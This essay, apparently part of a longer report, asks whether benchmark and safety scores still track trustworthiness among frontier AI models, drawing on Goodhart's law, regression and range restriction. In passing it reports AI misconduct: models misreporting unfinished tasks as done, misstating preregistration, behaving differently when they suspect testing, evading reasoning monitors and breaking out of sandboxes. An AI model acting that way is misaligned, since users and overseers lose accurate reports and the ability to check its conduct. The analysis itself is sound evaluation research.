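# Whether measured quality still indicates alignment in the most capable AI models

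## The claim and the ideas it rests on

People who pay for an AI model cannot see how it works inside, so before choosing one they rely on benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of tasks with graded answers), other users' ratings, a trial on their own work, and any safety tests the developer has published. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, have long worried that such evidence becomes a poorer guide as the systems being compared become more extreme. The worry matters most to someone choosing at the frontier, among the few most capable models available at a given time.

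A firm choosing a model in November 2026 to maintain its software and run its office routines would have shortlisted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for Astra and 61.2% for Gemini. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini led with 53.9% and Fable followed with 51.4%. Fable's safety record also looked good. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and that three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the underlying model before release.

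The competitor also had a clean report. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and includes a safety table beside the capability tables. On an internal test of safe computer use, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4% and Fable's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 9.5%. The firm therefore adds up the scores, confirms that the safety report contains nothing alarming, and chooses the model with the highest total. This seems sensible, though it is less clear how much the firm can learn this way about the model's conduct six months later, in the middle of a job that nobody is watching.

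### Measured quality, trustworthiness and the discrepancy

*Measured quality*, or M, is everything the firm could observe before relying on the model: benchmark scores, ratings, trial results and published safety tests. For a buyer, "alignment" means *trustworthiness*, or G (for "goal"), which is how reliably the model does what its users and developers intend in real use, including where nobody checks.

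Treating G as one number is a simplification. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, a model from earlier in the autumn, found that it went along with human misuse somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or report unfinished tasks as done. Which model deserves more trust therefore depends on the job. But for a given buyer and job, there is some order of trustworthiness among models, so a single number is enough to state the problem.

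El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the relation between the two quantities as

M = G + ξ

where ξ, the Greek letter xi, is the *discrepancy*: the part of measured quality that does not come from trustworthiness. The equation is true by definition, because they define ξ as M minus G. Nobody can refute it, and by itself it predicts nothing. It is useful because it moves the whole dispute onto ξ: how widely it varies from model to model, how often it is very large, and whether it has anything to do with G.

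For AI models, ξ has several sources. Much of it is skill, since a programming benchmark rewards a model that can program, and such a model may still delete files that its user told it to leave alone. Some comes from test conditions. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it reported that the model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different effort settings. Some of ξ may also come from how a model behaves when it is tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other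 recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

For most of their paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that ξ is independent of G, meaning that knowing how trustworthy a model is would not help predict how far its scores overstate its trustworthiness. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but the assumption is doubtful for AI models, since a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would have a large ξ because its G was low.

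The usual measure of how well M tracks G is their *correlation*, a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. At +1, one rises in a straight line with the other, at 0 there is no straight-line relationship between them, and at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, gives the example of arm strength and grip strength, which are highly correlated even though the person with the strongest arm in the data does not have the strongest grip.

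If ξ really is independent of G, the correlation, ρ, follows from a single ratio. Let ε² be the variance of ξ (variance being the standard measure of spread) divided by the variance of G. Then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

When discrepancy and trustworthiness have equal variance, ε is 1 and the correlation is about 0.71. When the variance of discrepancy is a third of the variance of trustworthiness, the correlation is about 0.87. Both variances depend on which models are included, so the correlation does too. It is generally lower among the five best models than across every model on the market.

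### Goodhart's law and its four types

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the breakdown happens. Garrabrant (2017) argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the name covers at least four different mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

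*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the winner's score is higher than its merit warrants. Good basketball players are tall, for example, but Garrabrant notes that the best player was only 6′3″ and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure was seen to correlate with the goal, and the correlation no longer holds. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, would have struggled to play at all. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

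The other two types involve someone acting on the measure. In *causal* Goodhart, a person raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. In *adversarial* Goodhart, a party with different aims learns what the measure is and games it, like aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) objects that the scheme's adversarial type is too broad to be very useful and that its regressional type does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart described a regularity collapsing, and in the basketball example the link between height and skill does not weaken. However, the scheme's use as a list of ways a choice can go wrong does not depend on what Goodhart meant.

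Manheim and Garrabrant draw a distinction between selection and intervention that is useful for a buyer. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, and a buyer only selects. Garrabrant even gives choosing between algorithms by their test results as a case where causal Goodhart cannot arise, because the choice does not change an algorithm's performance. This is right about the buyer's choice, but developers may have trained the model on tasks that resemble the tests, or picked which results to publish. Causal and adversarial effects are then already present when the buyer chooses, as part of ξ.

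### Three claims that sound alike

"Scores stop meaning much at the top" can stand for at least three different claims, and people slide between them easily.

One version of the claim is that measured quality correlates less strongly with trustworthiness among the leading models than among all models. Testing this requires measuring trustworthiness independently of the scores, in both weak and strong models, and comparing the two correlations. The estimate for the leading group will be rough because the group is small.

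Another claim is that the highest-scoring model is usually not the most trustworthy one. A correlation between scores and trustworthiness is not enough to test this, because the answer also depends on how many models are compared. Testing it requires ranking the leading models by trustworthiness accurately enough to identify which comes first. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) describes the general pattern with an example from tennis, where the players with the fastest serves on record are very good but were not the best players of their time.

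The boldest claim is that beyond some point, models with higher scores tend to be *less* trustworthy. This would be what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law, in which the correlation among the top candidates turns negative and stricter selection is harmful. Under their weak version, the correlation falls towards zero and stricter selection is useless. Evidence for a reversal has to show that higher-scoring models are less trustworthy on average than somewhat lower-scoring ones, by more than chance variation would produce. One top-ranked model that behaves badly is not enough, because an imperfect correlation would produce such cases anyway.

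The two milder claims can both be true while the bold one is false. Suppose that each extra point of score goes with half a point more trustworthiness on average, all the way up the scale, and that individual models land several points above or below that average. A model that scores 90 would then be 25 points more trustworthy, on average, than one that scores 40, and the scatter would hardly matter. But the expected difference between finalists at 88 and 90 is only one point, so the scatter mostly determines which is more trustworthy. If eight finalists score that close together, the most trustworthy is probably not the one that scored 90. A higher score is still better on average at every level, so a buyer who chose the 88 over the 90 would lose an expected point of trustworthiness.

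Lewis makes the same distinction. He considers whether the best performers fall short of the extreme because one can have "too much of a good thing" (great height reduces agility, for example), and guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common. But he thinks it would be strange if they explained every case, and his own explanation does not require them. He adds that some other candidate may well be better than the one you rate highest, but you do not know which, so your top-rated candidate is still the best choice.

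Which model the firm should choose from its shortlist depends on which claim the evidence supports. If only the two milder claims hold, the firm should still favour the leader, but treat a lead of a point or two as close to a tie and let price or a longer trial decide. If there is a reversal, it should deliberately buy something below the top. Even if the highest scorer is rarely the best, it doesn't follow that the firm should avoid it. That conclusion also requires evidence of a reversal, which is the hard part to establish.

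### Why the stakes rise with capability

This matters because buyers give the strongest models much larger jobs and check much less of the work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to find an open question in his field, register its hypothesis and methods in advance, analyse the data and write the paper. He spent under an hour on work that he thinks would have taken people months. The result was 182 pages long, and no human, including Mollick, has fully checked it. Fable had not preregistered the study. It kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. Mollick noticed, but a client outside the field might not have known to check, and the paper would have been just as impressive.

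Developers encourage the delegation. OpenAI tells users they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence" in Astra's judgment. On the same page, it reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

Anthropic described the general problem in April 2026, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, it often uses methods that ordinary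 users find hard to follow, and people are tempted to let it work unsupervised because it is useful. A companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic's claim is that risk depends on both how often a model fails and how much people entrust to it, not that models with better scores are less trustworthy. If a new model fails half as often per task but its users give it three times as many unsupervised tasks of the same kind, the number of failures rises by half, even though the model has become more trustworthy. A buyer in that position can choose the right model and still misjudge how much to leave to it.

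## What buyers observe and how strongly they select

Few companies compare every model on sale. They shortlist a few models from public rankings and existing suppliers, read what they can, try one or two, and learn the rest after they have paid. Most of the information they gather is about how well a model performs, with much less about whether it follows its instructions when nobody is checking.

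### Shortlists and leaderboards

*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 chief information officers and interviews with more than two dozen buyers, conducted for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Companies increasingly used outside rankings as a first filter, much as they use the research firm Gartner's charts to narrow a field of software vendors. The survey names one such ranking, LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Buyers didn't rely on rankings alone, and one said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback."

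Buyers also select for familiarity. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 senior managers at very large companies, and 65% preferred an established supplier's AI product where one existed, citing trust, integration and simpler procurement. They presumably meant trust in a vendor they already deal with, which is different from G, the trustworthiness of the model itself.

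Rankings don't measure G much more closely, since an Arena vote records only which answer a person preferred, and a benchmark score records only how many answers were right.

Small differences in rank are weak evidence even of performance. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. In 391 of 394 cases where one model ranked just above another provider's model, the gap was no larger than luck in the choice of test questions would explain. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, while a conventional test requires about 1.64. Gaps this small are partly to be expected when 395 models share one leaderboard, and they do not mean that the first model is no better than the fiftieth. But a firm's finalists are usually close together in rank, so their order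 may be mostly noise.

### System cards

System cards contain most of the direct evidence on trustworthiness that a buyer can get before signing, but they are hard to compare with one another.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards with their supporting documents, about 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a buyer would need about two hours to read one card and most of a working day to read a shortlist of three.

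Even a patient reader will have trouble comparing models, because the laboratories run different tests. Some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks and others on safety evaluations or deployment decisions. When two laboratories report the same benchmark, they may have run it under different conditions, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. xAI's Grok models had no extensive card until Grok 4.6. Laboratories often invent their own tests because the old ones no longer capture the risks they care about, so Campsie and colleagues do not blame them for doing so. But buyers can still find that two releases, each with pages of tables, have very few results in common.

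Suppose one laboratory tests whether its model admits to unfinished work, another tests whether its model resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and both report a large improvement over their previous model. A firm choosing between the models learns something about each company's progress but almost nothing about which model to prefer. "Our most aligned model" usually means the most aligned that the company itself has made. Anthropic's claim for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's for Astra can both be right if that is what each company means.

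Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a companion site to the article, condenses 28 cards from nine laboratories so that readers can compare the safety evidence and spot gaps in it. It cannot provide results for tests that a laboratory never ran, and even when several models have been tested on the same safety benchmarks, their ranking often differs from one benchmark to another.

### The trial and the months after it

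A trial on the firm's own work is better evidence than a leaderboard because it tests the tasks the firm needs done, but it still mostly measures performance. Staff quickly notice poor code, but serious misconduct is rare, so a short trial can easily miss it. If one model does something seriously wrong once in 500 tasks and another does so once in 5,000, the first has a 67% chance of a clean record over a 200-task trial and the second a 96% chance. A clean trial therefore favours the second model only slightly, even though it is ten times safer. The calculation also overstates how much a trial reveals, because it assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the model behaves during the trial as it will later.

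The best evidence on trustworthiness comes after purchase, when the model is doing the real job and the firm has logs, complaints and the occasional audit. By then, the firm will find that evidence harder to act on. Buyers told Wang and Xu that switching had become more expensive as they gave models longer tasks with many steps. One leader said their company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time.

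The record also goes out of date. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not switched, and only 11% had changed vendors. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users in the survey had moved to Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using the older Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. Most of those users had therefore left the model whose conduct they knew. What they had learned about Sonnet 3.5 probably still helped them judge the newer model, since successive models from one developer are likely to have a lot in common, but it is hard to know how much it helped.

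Many companies use several models and could in principle compare them on live work. In the 2026 a16z survey, 81% of respondents were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Companies building AI products use about 3.1 providers on average, according to *2026 State of AI* from ICONIQ, another investment firm. However, the main reason buyers gave a16z in 2025 for using several models was that different models suit different jobs. A company that uses one model for coding and another for customer letters gets little evidence of how the two compare on the same work.

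### What buyers pay for

Unlike surveys, which record what buyers say they care about, usage data show what they choose, but only on platforms that publish the data. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined three model releases using daily usage data from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and competitors had no obvious loss of users. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without a visible fall in the use of any comparable model, which suggests that they expanded the market. Popular coding and chat apps each used a mix of models, but these data are grouped by app, so some of the mix may come from different users who each stick to one model.

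Fradkin observes that buyers did not simply follow benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark where Claude, without its extended reasoning, scored 60.4%. Gemini was also cheaper, at $1.25 per million tokens (the chunks of text by which model providers charge) against $3. Perhaps Claude's users had noticed a real quality that the benchmark missed, such as reliability, or perhaps they knew the brand or had coding tools that worked well with it. Fradkin leaves this open. The comparison is also early, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended, and its free version limited how much developers could use it.

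*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used far more data from the same marketplace, covering over 100 trillion tokens. It found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. This figure is the slope of a line fitted across different models, so it doesn't measure the effect of cutting a model's price. Better models tend to cost more, so a strong preference for quality could mask an equally strong dislike of high prices. The data do show that expensive models can be very popular. Claude Sonnet 4 cost users about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was used somewhat more. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues work for OpenRouter, which sells access to these models, and for a16z.

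That is a reason for some caution, and the buyer surveys call for more. Menlo Ventures, which discloses that it invests in Anthropic, found in its 2025 survey that Anthropic led the enterprise market with 32% of usage against OpenAI's 25%. a16z, which discloses that it invests in OpenAI, found in its 2026 survey that OpenAI led, with 78% of companies using its models in production against 44% for Anthropic. Both findings may be accurate, because Menlo included start-ups and weighted the answers by usage, while a16z counted large companies and did not sample them at random.

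The evidence on how often safety makes buyers switch is thin. heise's *Changing of the guard* reports that in Menlo's 2025 survey, 61% named performance as a reason for changing provider, 36% named price and 22% named security and compliance. In the results Menlo published in November 2024, by contrast, 46% of organisations moving to a new model cited "security and safety considerations", slightly more than cited price (44%) or performance (42%), according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). That survey covered 600 IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees, according to Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024).

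The two surveys don't establish that interest in safety halved in eight months, because they covered different kinds of company, worded the category differently, and may have defined a switch differently. A bigger problem is that "security" in a procurement survey usually means protecting the company's data. A buyer could tick that box without considering whether the model follows instructions unsupervised. So even the 46% is an upper limit on the share of buyers who were selecting for trustworthiness, and the true share may be much lower.

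### When quality stays hidden

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what can happen to a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, a "lemon", will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then stop selling at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market of this kind for AI systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. After each decision,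 participants immediately learned whether it was correct, then got a new set of ten systems.

Some groups faced three lemons in every ten systems, some six and some nine. The researchers also varied what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score. By design, every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons. One more group, facing nine lemons in ten, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which revealed every lemon.

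Seeing accuracy scores did not clearly change how often people delegated, but it led them to choose better systems. When three in ten systems were low-quality "lemons", seeing the scores added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions. The gain was about 0.8 when six in ten were lemons, and too small to distinguish from chance when nine in ten were.

The make-up of the pools explains why the benefit shrank:

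| Lemons in ten | High-scoring systems | Good systems among them | Accuracy from always picking a high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 34% |

In the worst market, someone who always delegated to a high scorer would do worse than someone who never delegated. The scores had exposed only the lemons that scored badly. A buyer at the frontier is in a similar position from the start, because earlier filtering has removed the models with poor scores. A high score therefore no longer helps the buyer find a lemon, although there may be none among the remaining models.

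The group that could identify every lemon averaged about three more correct answers per ten than the group in the same market that saw only names. But the first group delegated only 58% of its decisions and earned about 18% less than if it had delegated all of them.

Experience did little to make up for the lack of disclosure. Participants who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of immediate feedback barely corrected them. Real buyers have the advantage of keeping the same model for months, so they can learn about that specific model, but nobody tells them after every task whether the model did it properly.

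The experiment is limited evidence about frontier models. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss, and no leading model is that bad. Prices were fixed and no sellers took part, so Akerlof's downward spiral could not occur. Its definition of quality also left out alignment. The structure of the problem still carries over, since good products and some bad ones share the same visible mark.

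### Is a choice among five models weak selection?

One might object that the buyer is hardly selecting at all. Goodhart's law is most worrying when someone searches a huge number of options for the highest score, and a firm with five finalists is comparing only a few. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred. Many buyers select even less, including the two-thirds in Menlo's survey who took their provider's next model without drawing up a shortlist.

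This seems to describe the buyer's part correctly. But developers have already narrowed the field before the buyer sees the five finalists, by deciding which experimental versions to train further, which finished version to submit to a leaderboard and which to release. A customer who always takes the provider's next model in effect leaves the whole selection to the developer.

Outsiders seldom learn how many versions a developer tried. The best-known figure comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, on a platform where users vote between answers. Yang and Chen use this number to calculate how such testing affects a published lead. If all 27 variants were exactly as good as a competitor's model, their scores would still differ a little by luck, and publishing only the highest would make the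 developer's model appear to be ahead. With 27 independent scores, the highest would be about two standard deviations above the average.

However, variants of one model share most of their training and tend to get the same questions wrong, so trying many of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than trying the same number of independent models. Across the range of similarities that Yang and Chen consider, a lead has to be as large after 27 related tries as after 5 to 19 independent ones.

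Nobody outside the developer knows how similar the hidden variants were, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each level of similarity, how many variants a developer could have tried before a given lead stopped looking solid. The top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors, one of only three leads out of 394 that looked solid before any correction. If the hidden variants' scores had a correlation of 0.56, that lead would still look solid after correcting for 17 variants, but not for 27. To hold up at 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 under stricter assumptions. On the board's second version, the fourth-placed model had a larger lead, 3.01 standard errors, which passed every correction at 27 variants.

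So the selection behind a shortlist can be much stronger than the buyer's own. If each of five developers had picked its best variant from 27, the firm's final choice would be one version out of 135, although the effective number would be a good deal smaller because variants from the same developer are similar.

It is less clear how much this should worry the firm. The figure of 27 comes from one company and one platform, and Yang and Chen do not infer that others did the same. Their method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of candidates in advance, so it does not cover versions built in response to earlier benchmark results. Choosing a version to train further often involves building such versions. This may well be the strongest form of selection, and nobody outside the laboratories has measured it.

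Yang and Chen study performance scores, and the inflation they calculate comes from luck with particular test questions. A buyer can largely remove that luck by running a trial on their own files, because the developer did not pick the variant for its results on those files. Selection could still favour other parts of the discrepancy ξ that would survive the trial, such as programming skill or a habit of behaving well whenever someone seems to be watching.

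Developers may also select for trustworthiness. They see their models in internal use and can discard a version that deceives its testers. If they do, this earlier selection would have made the shortlist safer. So although the weak-selection objection gives no good reason to think that selection is mild, the reply to it does not show that selection has made the finalists less trustworthy.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask each developer how many candidates it tried and for a record showing that it fixed the set of candidates before seeing any benchmark results. They point out that a count alone cannot show whether the developer did this. A buyer negotiating a large contract could ask for the same record, and for the safety results of the versions the developer rejected.

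## Why the best-scoring model is seldom the most trustworthy

Even if developers disclosed all of this, every model behaved the same in tests as in use, and the errors in the scores were modest and well behaved, the top-scoring model on the firm's shortlist would still, more often than not, be less trustworthy than some other model on it. This requires only several candidates and a correlation between score and trustworthiness somewhat below 1.

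### The ellipse

*Why the tails come apart* explains the pattern with a picture. If each model is a dot on a chart, with its score on the horizontal axis and its trustworthiness on the vertical axis, and the two are imperfectly correlated, the dots usually form a tilted ellipse. The weaker the correlation, the rounder the ellipse. Because the ellipse's upper right end is rounded, the rightmost dot, the model with the highest score, sits a little below the topmost dot, the most trustworthy model. Lewis's first example is a chart of baseball pitches. A ball's speed as it leaves the pitcher's hand is very closely related to its speed as it crosses the plate, but the fastest balls out of the hand were not the fastest across the plate.

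The explanation is mostly that so few people have the very highest scores. Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten is typically about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 is about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore typically comes from the larger group, despite being less intelligent than all ten.

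A model's score M is the sum of its trustworthiness G and a discrepancy ξ, so M = G + ξ. Very few models are extremely trustworthy, and many more are very trustworthy. Because the second group is larger, it probably includes a model whose discrepancy is favourable enough to give it the top score.

When the two ingredients vary equally, as in Lewis's example, the correlation between either one and the total is about 0.71. With that correlation, someone four standard deviations above the mean on one measure will be, on average, 2.8 above it on the other. The essay gives a figure of two because it mistakenly multiplies by the square of the correlation instead of the correlation itself. Extreme candidates still fall back towards the average, but less than the essay's figure suggests.

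Readers of the essay also pointed out that this is regression to the mean, in which an extreme result on one measure tends to go with a less extreme result on any measure imperfectly related to it. They were right about the mathematics, and regressional Goodhart is the same effect when someone selects candidates by score. Regression to the mean describes how far the top scorer probably falls short of its score, while Lewis's ellipse emphasizes that one of the other candidates is probably better on the quality being measured.

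### The odds that the top scorer is best

The chance that the best-scoring model is also the most trustworthy depends on the number of candidates as well as the correlation between the two measures. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses simulations to find how strong the correlation must be for the top candidate on one measure to have an even chance of being top on the other. The required correlation is about 0.43 with three candidates, 0.66 with five, 0.78 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred. For any correlation below 1, the chance keeps falling as candidates are added, and with *n* candidates it eventually approaches 1 in *n*, the same as a random pick.

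Those simulations draw the candidates at random, but a buyer's finalists all come from the top of the market, where the scores are closer together. Suppose the finalists are the top five scorers among fifty models, and the correlation between score and trustworthiness across all fifty is 0.7, an illustrative value used in the rest of this section. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the top scorer is the most trustworthy of the five about 38% of the time. That is better than the 20% chance for a random pick, and better than the chance for any other finalist, but at least one of the other four is usually more trustworthy than the top scorer.

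*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* warns against concluding that one trait does not matter to another because the same candidate does not come first on both. With enough candidates, this will happen even at a correlation of 0.9999. A buyer also has little reason to care about the chance of picking the single most trustworthy model, since a firm that ends up with the second most trustworthy of fifty has still done very well.

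### Why the correlation falls among the finalists

Dropping the weak candidates also lowers the correlation among those that remain. Universities have long faced this effect, known as range restriction. They want to know whether an entrance test predicts success in a degree, but they see degree results only for the students they admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among admitted students.

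The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Measure scores and trustworthiness in standard deviations from the market average, and let *r* be the correlation between them across the whole market. A model's expected trustworthiness is then *r* times its score, and actual models scatter around that line with a variance of 1 − r². Now drop all the models below some score. The line and the scatter around it stay as they were, but the spread of the scores shrinks. Call the new spread, divided by the old one, *u*. Among the survivors, differences in score contribute only r²u² to the variance of trustworthiness, while the scatter still contributes 1 − r². The new correlation, r′, is the square root of the score's share of the total:

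r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.7 and the buyer keeps the top tenth of the market, u is about 0.41 and r′ is about 0.37. Differences in score account for 14% of the variance in trustworthiness within that top tenth, compared with 49% in the whole market.

| Share of models kept | Spread of scores (u) | Correlation if r = 0.7 | Correlation if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
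| Top half | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Top quarter | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The same calculation applies to any narrow range of scores. A buyer who considered only the middle tenth of the market would find an even lower correlation, about 0.07, because scores there are closer together. So a low correlation among frontier models doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong with their scores.

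Robert Thorndike devised a correction that estimates the correlation in the whole group from the correlation among the selected candidates. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) says the correction assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter is equally wide at every level. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.37 in the top tenth of models, and knew that u was 0.41, could work back to 0.7 for the whole group. If the line bends at the top, or the scatter widens, the correction gives the wrong answer. The correlation would fall among the top models whether or not the relationship itself had changed, so the researcher would have to compare the slope and the scatter in the two groups to find out.

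With only a handful of models, even the sign of the correlation is unreliable. If the correlation in the top tenth is really 0.37, about a quarter of random samples of five models from that group will show a negative correlation, with trustworthiness appearing to fall as scores rise.

Selecting people by the sum of two scores can produce a negative correlation between the scores much more systematically. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants whose entrance test results and school grades were unrelated, and admitted the 20% with the highest sum of the two. Among those admitted, test results and grades had a correlation of −0.71. An applicant with poor grades could get in only with an excellent test result, and vice versa, so the admitted students tended to be strong on one and weaker on the other. The test's correlation with later success also fell, from 0.57 among all applicants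 to 0.37 among those admitted.

A firm that shortlists the models with the highest combined capability and safety scores may well find that its more capable finalists have worse safety results, even if the two are unrelated across the market. This would look like evidence that better-scoring models are less trustworthy, but the firm would have created the pattern by selecting on the combined score.

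### Two models with nearly the same score

Suppose the firm has narrowed its choice to two models, which score 2.5 and 2.3 standard deviations above the market average. With a correlation of 0.7, their expected trustworthiness is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 and 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.61. Each model's actual trustworthiness varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71.

The two expected values differ by 0.14. This difference is more uncertain than either value alone, because both could be off. Its standard deviation is 0.71 × √2, or about 1.01. The lead is small compared with that, so the higher scorer is the more trustworthy model only about 55% of the time.

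The result does not depend much on the correlation chosen for the example. The chance that the higher scorer is more trustworthy is 53% at a correlation of 0.5 and 61% at 0.9. With a correlation of 0.7, the firm would need to see a lead of nearly one standard deviation of the whole market to be 75% sure, and about 1.85 standard deviations to be 90% sure. Two frontier models will rarely be that far apart.

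The higher-scoring model is still a better choice than the one that scored 2.3, because expected trustworthiness rises by 0.7 units with each extra unit of score, among the top models as everywhere else. This calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If they are heavy-tailed, with a few enormous discrepancies, a very high score can stop being a good sign.

The calculation shows that the firm has learned little from the lead. Two such models typically differ in trustworthiness by about 0.8 standard deviations, in either direction. Picking the higher scorer gains the firm 0.14 on average over picking the lower one. If the firm could find out which model was more trustworthy, it would gain another 0.34 on average.

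### How unstable the top ranks are

Researchers can't yet check these figures directly for trustworthiness, because that would require an accurate ranking of the leading models by how they behave in use. For capability scores, they can see how often removing a source of error changes the order of the leading models.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* how much of the top-scoring model's score is luck in the choice of test questions. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, ranked all the models on that set, and recorded how far the winner's score on it exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over thousands of draws and rescaled it for the number of tasks to estimate how much the published leader's score is inflated.

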